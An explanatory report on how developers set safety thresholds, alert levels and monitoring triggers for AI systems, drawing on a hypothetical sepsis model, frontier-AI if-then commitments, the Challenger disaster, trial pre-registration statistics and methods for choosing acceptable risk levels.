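# Setting safety thresholds and monitoring triggers at the start of AI development

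## What thresholds, alert levels and monitoring triggers are

A safety threshold for an AI system is a limit that its developers write down in advance, together with what they will do if the system reaches it. The limit may concern the harm the system could cause, what it can do, or the amount of computation used to train it. A monitoring trigger applies once people are using the system. It is a value or pattern in the incoming data that sets off a response the developers have already chosen. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits since at least the 1980s. In AI, the practice took shape in 2023 and 2024, mostly around frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but it applies just as well to a small system with one job.

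### A small system: the sepsis model

A hypothetical hospital group wants a model that warns staff when a patient is developing sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model will read vital signs and laboratory results and flag patients for a nurse to examine. Before anyone trains it, the group sets a written limit of 15% on the share of cases the model may miss. If 200 patients develop sepsis in a year, the model must flag at least 170 of them.

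The group can write such a limit early because it knows what the model is for. Its own nurses will use the model to flag patients who may have sepsis, and the group's greatest concern is missing a patient who has it. Its doctors will also learn fairly soon which patients had sepsis, so the group can count the cases the model missed.

### The vocabulary

In this field, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this definition and gives the example of a company that releases a system and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. The general standard, ISO 31000 (*Risk management*, 2018), defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes unexpected good outcomes as well as bad ones. The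 narrower definition suits thresholds better because it keeps benefits out of the measurement. Benefits matter later, when someone has to choose how much risk to accept.

A risk criterion is a standard for judging whether a risk is acceptable. NIST, the US standards agency, uses ISO's wording in its glossary entry *risk criteria*: "terms of reference against which the significance of a risk is evaluated". Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its criteria at the start of a risk assessment and compares the results with them afterwards. It may then treat the risk, analyse it further, leave things as they are, or reconsider its objectives. The standard also describes the criteria as "dynamic" and says they should be reviewed continually, so a criterion set in advance can change later. Criteria can be numbers, like the hospital's 15%, or rules in words, such as the demand that a risk be "as low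 as reasonably practicable".

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the probability of a harm of a given size over a given time. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance, under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have an average of one such failure per century. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

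By this strict definition, the hospital's 15% is a risk criterion but not a risk threshold. It limits missed cases, and a missed case leads to harm only if the nurses and doctors also overlook the patient. The miss rate is a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that tracks how large a risk is. The nurses' rounds are a safeguard, a measure that lowers risk. The share of rounds the nurses complete on time would be a key control indicator, because it tracks how well the safeguard works. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is the residual risk.

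A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, used as a proxy for risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Companies use this type of threshold most, largely because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. However, it can leave the underlying judgement about risk unstated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many companies never link the capabilities they name to real-world impact, so readers have to infer the companies' risk thresholds from the responses they choose.

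Definitions of "capability threshold" vary. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined the term for its 166 expert respondents as covering both a capability and the safeguards adequate to it. It used "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. This report uses a simpler definition, in which the threshold is the capability alone and the safeguards are the response to it.

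A compute threshold is a limit set as an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers can forecast this number before training starts, so it is a convenient first filter. It isn't enough to determine whether a model is dangerous, because an efficiently trained model can be dangerous even if it falls below the threshold, and a larger model that exceeds it can be harmless.

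An alert level is a value set short of the limit, to leave time to act before the system reaches the limit. If the limit is a 15% miss rate, the hospital might open an investigation at 12%. For frontier models, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) includes the same idea under the name "buffer thresholds".

A trigger point is an event or date in development at which someone must run an assessment. A model that reaches one may be harmless. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), the company that develops the Claude models, committed to testing for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computation.

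Finally, a monitoring trigger applies to a system in use. If the number of flags on a ward doubles from one week to the next, the hospital's engineers check whether a laboratory has changed how it reports results. Operators of general-purpose models have more to monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists users' inputs, the model's outputs, its internal computations and its written reasoning. It also lists possible responses, including logging, filtering, flagging abnormal activity and shutting the system down.

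### What developers can fix at each stage

Real projects loop back on themselves, but most pass through the same stages.

| Stage | What developers can fix or must do | In the sepsis project |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose the harms that count, the risk criterion, and who has the authority to stop | The model may miss at most 15% of cases |
| Design | Choose safeguards, trigger points and the response to each limit | Nurses keep up their usual rounds, flag or no flag |
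| Data | Define what the test will count, and hold back records for it | The group agrees on one definition of sepsis and sets aside records for the test |
| Training | Run the assessments due at each trigger point | Engineers check interim versions on the agreed dates |
| Testing | Compare results with the criterion, which stays as written | Engineers count the missed cases in the held-back records |
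| Release | Fix the monitoring triggers and name the reference version, with which all later versions are compared | The version that passed becomes the reference |
| Use | Watch the data and carry out the stated responses | Staff review missed cases every month |
| Update | Decide which assessments the change calls for, and repeat them | A retrained model faces the same 15% limit |
| Retirement | Withdraw the system under conditions written earlier | Wards go back to screening without the model |

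"At the start" therefore covers more than one date, but where possible it means before training. A limit on acceptable harm depends on what the system is for, and the hospital knows that before it has a model. Developers of frontier models have another reason to set limits before training. As the UK government points out, training a high-risk system can lead to harm even if the developer never releases it, because the model may leak or someone may steal it.

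The hospital has to set some values later. For example, it cannot say how many flags would be abnormal until it has a working model and has seen how often that model normally raises them. The minimum rule is that people write down each limit before they know the results it will be used to assess. Under this rule, the group can set a monitoring trigger after the laboratory test and before the first patient, but not after reading the first month's figures from the wards.

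Release is a firmer deadline for setting limits on some systems than on others. The hospital can switch its model off, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) cannot recall them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses. For such a model, the "Retirement" row is nearly empty, and any limit meant to affect the release has to be in place before it.

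### Frontier models and the if-then commitment

A limit for a frontier model is harder to write than the sepsis limit. People use the same model for thousands of purposes, and its developers cannot list all of them beforehand, let alone all the harms, or predict when a given ability will appear. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive contrasted this with other industries (Amodei, 2023). He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had designed into it, such as supersonic speed. And when the harm is a mass-casualty attack, nobody can let cases accumulate in order to calculate a rate.

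Developers have responded with if-then commitments, which state that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. The developer has to say what safeguards X would require, but does not have to predict whether or when a model will be able to do X.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, works through one such commitment in detail. The "tripwire capability" is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that an attempt to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon would have a substantial chance of success. The developer of a model with this capability may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. In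 practice, such a developer would probably have to pause development as soon as tests indicate that the capability is near.

Part of the appeal is political, because someone who expects a given capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can sign the same commitment. The second person expects it to require little beyond testing. The commitment also helps a company plan what to build and by when. If the company expects the capability in two years, its security team has two years to prepare. Models without the capability don't have to meet the added requirements.

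The "if" in an if-then commitment is its weak point, because testers can miss an ability by prompting the model badly or giving it too few tools, and because the commitment covers only the capabilities that someone thought to name. In its list, the UK government considers it unlikely that any set of predefined tests could detect every identified risk reliably enough, and suggests that assessors also weigh unexpected observations and expert forecasts.

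Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with the unknown by making its commitments in stages. It sorted models into AI safety levels, each with its own capabilities and required safeguards. The company described level 2, where it placed its models of the time, and level 3. It left level 4 open and promised to define the tests for it before training any level 3 model, arguing that definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". This keeps to the minimum rule, since the criteria for each level still come before the results, but it meant that in 2023 nobody inside or outside the company could say what level 4 would require.

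### Origins

Numerical limits on risk come from engineering, as the aviation and nuclear figures show. The if-then form came to AI through ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic credited when it published its policy on 19 September 2023. The policy's levels are loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy one large difference from the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, in that the higher AI levels covered systems nobody had yet built.

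Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a document, now usually called a safety framework. A safety framework publicly states a company's thresholds for frontier models and what happens when a model reaches them. Five weeks after Anthropic published its framework, on 27 October 2023, the UK government published a list of emerging practices ahead of the AI Safety Summit. The practices, which were all optional, included setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards for each one, and preparing to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

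At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks stating which severe risks they would consider intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds, according to a UK government press release. They also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", according to the text quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In a separate statement, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More companies later signed the companies' agreement, bringing the total to 20. Eight of the 20 had still not published a framework by November 2025.

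## Why the criteria are set before the results are known

People who set a limit before training know less about the system than they will after testing it, so the rule that limits come before results needs a justification. People usually give four arguments for it: judgement suffers when a launch is near, choosing a criterion after seeing the results lets more bad systems through, engineers have to prepare some measurements long before anyone needs them, and outsiders can check a decision only against something written down. These arguments support different parts of the rule, and some prove less than people often assume.

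### Pressure near a launch

By the time a system is ready for release, the people who judge its risk usually also stand to lose from a delay. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies then have strong incentives to argue that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. If a written limit already exists, anyone who wants to accept more risk has to change it, and colleagues can see the change.

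The best-known case of people gradually accepting more risk is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had unexpectedly eroded some of the rings. Each time, engineers studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". In *System Effects*, she describes how the warnings looked at the time. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again. Eventually erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. At each review they compared the new damage with what they had accepted last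 time rather than with the conservative standard of 1977, so the acceptable amount of damage grew over the years without anyone deciding that it should.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the criteria in flight reviews "often develop a gradually decreasing strictness". He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000.

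On the eve of the Challenger launch, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature of any previous launch. NASA officials questioned the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Other parts of the boosters already had low-temperature limits. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident about limits for the recovery batteries and the fuel service module. But Charlie Stevenson, who had taken temperature readings around the launch pad, told the commission that no requirement covered the booster's temperature in the area he was asked about. The engineers therefore had to argue for a limit the night before the launch, with officials who had a schedule to keep.

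The lesson of the case is less clear. The commission blamed failures of communication, and thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. If so, NASA mostly needed better reporting. Vaughan disagrees. She argues that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, and that the question was how they had come to define its risk. NASA already had a four-tier review before each flight, and its staff believed that by following every rule they had done all they could for safety. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a similar history with pieces of insulating foam.

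If Vaughan is right, besides having criteria written in advance, reviewers have to compare each new result with the original limit, whatever they accepted last time. The Challenger case can't show how often gradually relaxing limits leads to harm, though, because investigators rarely study organisations that relaxed theirs without harm.

### What choosing afterwards does to the odds

The statistical argument applies even when everyone is honest and nobody is under pressure. Suppose the hospital group has trained a sepsis model that misses too many patients. Any test on a limited number of patients has some chance, say 5%, of passing such a model by luck.

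Now suppose the group never settled how to count a missed case. It could require a flag within three hours or within six, use a broader or a narrower definition of sepsis, or leave out patients who were already ill on arrival. Say this gives it five measures, each with a 5% chance of a false pass. If the measures are independent, the chance that the bad model fails all five is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. The chance that it passes at least one is therefore:

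1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.23

If the five measures were independent, a group that looked at all five results and then chose the most favorable measure as its criterion would pass a bad model 23% of the time. Measures taken on the same patients are correlated, so the real figure would normally fall between 5% and 23%.

The group can still use all five measures if it decides beforehand how to combine them. It could name one as the main measure. It could make each test stricter, with a false-pass chance of about 1%, which brings the chance of at least one false pass back to about 5%. Or it could require a pass on all five, which makes a false pass very unlikely but also rejects more good models. A good model with a 95% chance of passing each independent test would pass all five only 77% of the time.

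A similar problem arises with a single measure if the group keeps checking it as the data come in and stops at the first good result. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for a trial of two treatments that are in fact equally good. A single test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance of at least one such error is 14%. With ten it is 19%, and with twenty it is 25%. Five looks produce fewer errors than five independent measures because each look includes all the patients from the earlier ones. (Pocock counts errors in both directions, whereas a false pass is an error in one direction, so the exact rate for a safety test would differ.)

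The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. For five looks, Pocock replaces the 5% level with 1.58%, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. The method only requires researchers to decide in advance how many looks they will take. In his example, a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other by the fifth look. That difference would pass an ordinary 5% test but misses the stricter level, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive". Few researchers at the time worked this way. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 investigators had looked at results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had no stopping rule.

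Software companies face the same problem when they compare two versions of a product on live users. According to *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, checking the results twice without correction raises the false-positive rate above 8%, and checking four times raises it to 11%. With one interim check, the corrected designs needed at most 502 to 519 people per group, only slightly more than the 500 needed in a fixed design.

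The effect of checking results early depends on which results can end the test. In the same analysis, checks that could end a test only for disappointing results made a false success less likely. A developer can therefore test a model for danger as often as it likes and stop at the first bad sign, though this will produce some false alarms. It has to count and correct for only the checks at which the model could pass.

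### What engineers have to build in

Some evidence is lost for good if nobody plans to collect it. To test the sepsis model fairly, the hospital group needs patient records that the model has never seen. If its engineers train the model on every record they have, they can't recover a clean test set from those records later. Measuring missed cases once the model is in use also takes preparation. The software has to log each score and when it was produced, and the hospital has to find out which unflagged patients turned out to have sepsis. Safeguards need lead time too, since extra nursing rounds require staff and a budget.

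Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, ran into this problem the night before the Challenger launch. In his account on the Online Ethics Center website, he recalls that people asked him several times to quantify his concerns. He answered that he couldn't, because he had been trying to get more data since October and had only what he had already shown them. Clinical trials can have the same problem. A stopping rule works only if patients' results reach the statistician promptly, and Pocock observed that in many trials they did not.

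This argument supports deciding early what to measure, but it gives little reason to set the limit early. A hospital that kept good logs and held back enough records could choose its 15% limit much later without making the engineering any harder. Developers can also add some safeguards late, such as a filter on a model's outputs. But they need to secure the weights before a theft, because improving security afterward does not get the weights back.

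### What outsiders can check

A patients' group that wants to check whether the hospital kept to its own standard needs to see what the standard was and when the hospital wrote it. In medical research, trial registration provides this kind of record. Researchers enter their plans, including the main outcome they will measure, in a public registry. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required them to do this before the first patient enrols, so anyone can compare the published outcome with the registered one.

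If researchers register a trial late, readers can't check whether the reported outcome is the one originally planned. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) covers 362 trials in journals on digestive and liver disease. Researchers registered 249 of them beforehand, 63 late and 50 not at all. Readers of 113 trials therefore had no earlier public statement to compare the results with.

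Someone also has to compare the results with the criteria set beforehand. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) examined 67 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Although the reviewers were professionals whose job was to judge the trials, only 17 of the reviews mentioned whether any of their trials had been registered, and only 7 did so systematically.

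Published safety frameworks for frontier models partly serve as a registry. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by expecting companies to define their risk levels beforehand. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this keeps companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, but criticises the Code for requiring them to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) points out that companies still choose the levels themselves. A company can therefore follow its criteria exactly and still accept a risk that most people would reject.

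### Evidence from medicine and psychology

If choosing criteria after seeing the results lets weak results through, successes should become rarer when researchers have to choose beforehand. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this pattern in 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs or dietary supplements, all funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered before publication, and only 2 of them (8%) showed such a benefit.

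Twelve of the 25 trials in the later group found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome, which supports the statistical explanation. Kaplan and Irvin argue that almost half of the trials might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome at the end.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The comparison is also limited because Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether researchers registered a trial before publishing it, which is a weaker condition than registering it before it began. Their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public. Researchers on those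 trials may have chosen their main outcomes properly in earlier documents or may have registered them late, and the comparison doesn't show which.

Dechartres and colleagues avoided the before-and-after problem by comparing trials within the same review, which tested similar treatments for the same condition. Trials without prior registration tended to show larger benefits. The ratio of the two groups' odds ratios was 0.81, where 1 would mean no difference and lower values mean larger benefits in these trials. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

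Results from single fields are mixed. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018) reports that in ten leading journals of US medical societies, 89% of unregistered trials (31 of 35) had favourable findings, against 64% of registered ones (251 of 390). *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* (2019) reports significant results for 53% of registered acupuncture trials and 56% of unregistered ones. Those registered beforehand were slightly more likely to have significant results than the rest, though the difference could easily be chance.

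Psychology has tried a stricter arrangement called a registered report, in which the journal reviews the study plan and accepts the article before the researchers do the work (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An excess of positive results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The first hypothesis found support in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

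Fixing the hypothesis early explains at most part of this very large gap. Journals normally prefer positive results, but that preference doesn't affect registered reports because the journal accepts them before the results are known. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers file a plan without prior journal review, seems to make much less difference. Among 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or prize for preregistration, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without it. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116, so planning ahead may have improved the research in other ways.

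Most of these studies measured how often researchers reported success, while Dechartres and colleagues compared the size of the reported benefits. None of them can show which reported benefits were false, and part of the fall from 57% to 8% could reflect treatments that worked. But the contrast between registered reports and plain preregistration suggests that writing a plan down has less effect than having an outsider approve it and removing the reward for a good result.

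Applying any of this to AI is an inference. The arithmetic of false passes holds for any test with random error, but the effect may not be the same size in AI as in medicine. A direct test would compare models judged by criteria written before the results with similar models judged by criteria written afterward. That would be hard with frontier models, because each company releases few of them and changes its tests between releases.

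### The case against fixing criteria early

The main objection to setting criteria early is that people don't yet know what they will need to control. For example, the hospital group capped missed sepsis cases at 15% but set no limit on false alarms. Suppose 10,000 patients pass through its wards in a year and 200 develop sepsis. A model that flags every patient misses nobody, so it meets the criterion. But it also sends nurses to 9,800 patients who don't have sepsis, and the nurses would soon stop responding to flags. Engineers whose only target is the miss rate will tend towards such a model, even if none intends to cheat.

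A limit can also be too strict. If nurses on their own miss 30% of sepsis cases, a model that misses 16% might save lives, but the written limit would still keep it off the wards. The people setting limits for frontier models know even less, and Anthropic later found that its detailed lists of requirements were too rigid.

Setting limits early doesn't remove the pressure on judgement. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, concede that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates of risk. Those estimates are so uncertain that a company can reach the answer it wants and still look rigorous. They suggest bringing in outside assessors or splitting an estimate into parts. For a biological attack, separate people could estimate how much the model helps with coming up with the idea and with acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the material,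 which would make the total harder to manipulate. Until the estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them.

Pocock took a similar view of stopping rules in medicine. He expected the final decision to end a trial to remain subjective, and wanted the statistics to be a primary factor in it.

### What can be fixed early and what may have to wait

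The objection is strong for detailed tests but much weaker for the rest of a criterion. The hospital group can use a working model to measure how many patients it misses, but that measurement can't determine how many missed patients the group ought to accept. The group can therefore separate the decisions that require a working model from those that don't.

| Decision | When to make it | In the sepsis project |
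|---|---|---|
| The harm that counts | Before training | Staff overlook a patient who has sepsis |
| The tolerance | Before training | The model misses at most 15% of cases |
| Who decides | Before training | A senior doctor who does not answer for the launch date |
| The rule for revision | Before training | The doctor may change a limit only for a written, dated reason that does not depend on the model's score |
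| The exact test | Before anyone sees its results | The group names the records, the definition of a missed case and the number of looks |

A tolerance set early can still be based on data. Koessler and colleagues note that where AI adds to an existing danger, someone has to estimate the existing risk before setting a limit on the increase. The hospital could likewise measure how many cases its nurses miss before it settles on 15%.

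The rule for revision addresses much of the complaint about rigidity. If the group learns halfway through that nurses overlook 30% of cases, it can reconsider the limit, because that reason would be just as good whatever the model had scored. Deciding that 20% was always reasonable after the model scores 18% isn't a valid reason, because it depends on the score. Adding a limit on false alarms makes the standard stricter, so the group can add one as soon as it notices that it's missing. When the group changes a limit, it should keep the old one on record and report how the model did against it, so that outsiders can judge the change.

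*Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (2025) examines medical trials that have to switch their main outcome partway through for reasons outside the trial. In its simulations, ignoring the switch in the analysis produced false successes up to about 6% of the time, while a corrected test kept the rate at about 2.5%. A test can therefore remain sound after a revision, provided the analysis takes the change into account.

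Developers have the most reason to delay writing the exact test, because nobody can write good questions about an ability that no model has yet shown, and a test written two years early may be too easy by the time it is needed. But a developer can settle the questions, the scoring, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts before the first run. If the developer leaves the number of attempts open, it can keep testing a model that should fail until the model passes.

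## How an acceptable level of risk is chosen

A hospital can base its limit for missed sepsis cases on the share its nurses already miss. Developers of frontier models have no such record for a disaster that has never happened, and most of the people it would harm have no dealings with the developers. Regulators in other industries have several methods for choosing a limit, but their results can differ by a factor of ten or more.

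### The form of a risk threshold

As a formula, a risk threshold combines a size of harm S, a period T and a highest acceptable probability p:

P(harm of at least size S within time T) ≤ p

Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses this form in its guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as an intolerable risk if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Here S is 50 deaths, T is one year and p is 1 in 5,000.

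A threshold without all three is hard to apply. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes a chance of about 1 in 100 over a century, so p is hard to interpret without T. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined S, calling a harm severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it gave no p at which such harm would be unacceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework at 10% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

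Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide whose risk it limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the yearly chance that a single person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event with many deaths. Suppose an accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and would kill 1,000 of a city's million residents. Each resident's yearly risk is 1 in 10 million, below the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. A limit on individual risk at that level would therefore allow an accident that kills 1,000 people.

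When AI adds to an existing danger, a threshold can limit the increase:

P(harm ≥ S within T, with the system) − P(harm ≥ S within T, without it) ≤ Δp

This difference is the marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, and total risk for dangers that AI creates. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

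### Borrowed numbers and the British rule

The simplest way to choose an acceptable level of risk is to borrow one from an industry that already has one. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. At the first limit, 100 reactors would have an average of one damaged core per century. France sets a stricter limit on reactor failure, so the technology alone does not determine the number.

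The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on a comparison with other risks, but it still had to choose what fraction of those risks was acceptable. Its 1986 policy statement sets the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for someone living near a plant, at no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.

Limits like these are hard to carry over to AI because the units differ. If people used a general-purpose model for a billion hours a day, the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would allow one catastrophe a day. An aircraft also carries a limited number of people, while a pathogen can spread. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2024 tended to agree with basing risk thresholds on those of other industries, but also with the concern that such thresholds may not apply to AI. The average ratings were 0.61 and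 0.82, respectively, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

British nuclear regulators also use the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule usually sets two limits on risk. The operator may not run the plant if the risk is above the upper limit, whatever the plant's benefits, and does not have to reduce the risk further if it is below the lower limit. Between the two, the operator must add every available safeguard unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

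Suppose a company's model falls between the two limits. A new filter would cost $1 million a year and lower the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people by 1 in 100,000, preventing an average of 0.1 deaths a year. If the company values preventing a death at $5 million, the filter is worth $500,000 a year, half of what it costs. The company would reject the filter under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP it would probably have to install it, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

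ALARP gives companies a reason to keep reducing risk after they have met the upper limit, and the surveyed experts supported such an arrangement (0.90). However, regulators must judge each case separately and still need another method for setting the two limits.

### Benefits, current practice and public preferences

Cost-benefit analysis can produce a limit directly. If a system brings benefits worth B each year and the disaster would cost L, the benefits outweigh the expected loss as long as:

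p < B / L

If the benefits are $5 billion a year and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the highest acceptable chance of disaster is 1 in 2,000 per year. If the benefits are a tenth as large, it is 1 in 20,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly examines what probability of human extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. Extinction has no market price, so the answer depends heavily on how much the planner values survival and future generations relative to extra wealth.

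In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to sort AI systems by risk. They concluded that benefits should count, since holding back a safe system also does harm (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025). But it is hard to tell how much one model adds to productivity or medical research, and harder to weigh that against expected deaths from terrorism, so *Risk Tiers* recommends setting limits on harm alone for now. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also describes cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit where uncertainty is high and many of the harms cannot be quantified. Cost-benefit analysis also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses, so a large gain for a company's customers could justify a risk to people who never use its product.

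Another method is to compare a new system with current practice. European transport regulators apply a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. The hospital could apply it by requiring that nurses with the model miss no more cases than nurses without it. This works well for the hospital, but where current practice is bad, the principle would allow a new system that is no better. Developers can't use this method for an entirely new kind of disaster because they have nothing to compare it with.

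People's behaviour also gives some evidence of the risks they accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones. Most victims of an AI disaster would not have chosen the risk, so the risks people accept when they drive or ski are a poor guide to acceptable risk from AI. The surveyed experts were neutral (−0.02) about basing thresholds on such behaviour.

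The alternative is to ask people how much risk they would accept, and Caputo and colleagues suggest surveys of the affected population as one place to start. Some respondents to the threshold survey worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. Technical knowledge matters more for estimating a risk than for deciding how much of it to accept, although few people have a clear sense of the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

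None of these methods has strong support among experts. In the survey, expert opinion scored 0.63 as a basis for risk thresholds and cost-benefit analysis scored 0.59, about the same as borrowing from other industries. There was more support for having a threshold for unacceptable risk at all, which scored 1.25. Most of the people invited came from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, so the results may not reflect the views of the wider field.

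### A worked risk budget

However society chooses its tolerance, someone has to divide it among the companies that create the risk. Take a disaster in which an attacker uses AI to kill a large number of people, and suppose, with invented figures, that society tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI causes it. Ten developers share the tolerance equally, so each may add 1 in 100,000. Experts expect 20 attempts a year. For chances this small, the yearly risk is close to the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. Each developer's model may therefore raise the chance of success per attempt by at most:

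(1/10,000) ÷ 10 ÷ 20 = 5 in 10 million

This limit depends on every figure that went into it.

| Change to one assumption | Largest permitted rise per attempt |
|---|---|
| No change | 5 in 10 million |
| Society tolerates 1 in 1,000 a year | 50 in 10 million |
| Society tolerates 1 in a million a year | 0.05 in 10 million |
| Five developers share the tolerance | 10 in 10 million |
| One developer receives half of the tolerance | 25 in 10 million for that developer |
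| Experts expect 200 attempts a year | 0.5 in 10 million |
| The same tolerance must cover five kinds of disaster | 1 in 10 million |
| Each attacker uses only one model, and attempts are spread evenly | 50 in 10 million |

The last row shows that the original calculation assumes every attacker gets help from all ten models and that the help adds up. If each attacker uses only one model, each model assists two attempts a year instead of 20, and its limit is ten times looser. If the combined risk from several models is greater than the sum of their separate risks, the limit has to be tighter than in the original calculation.

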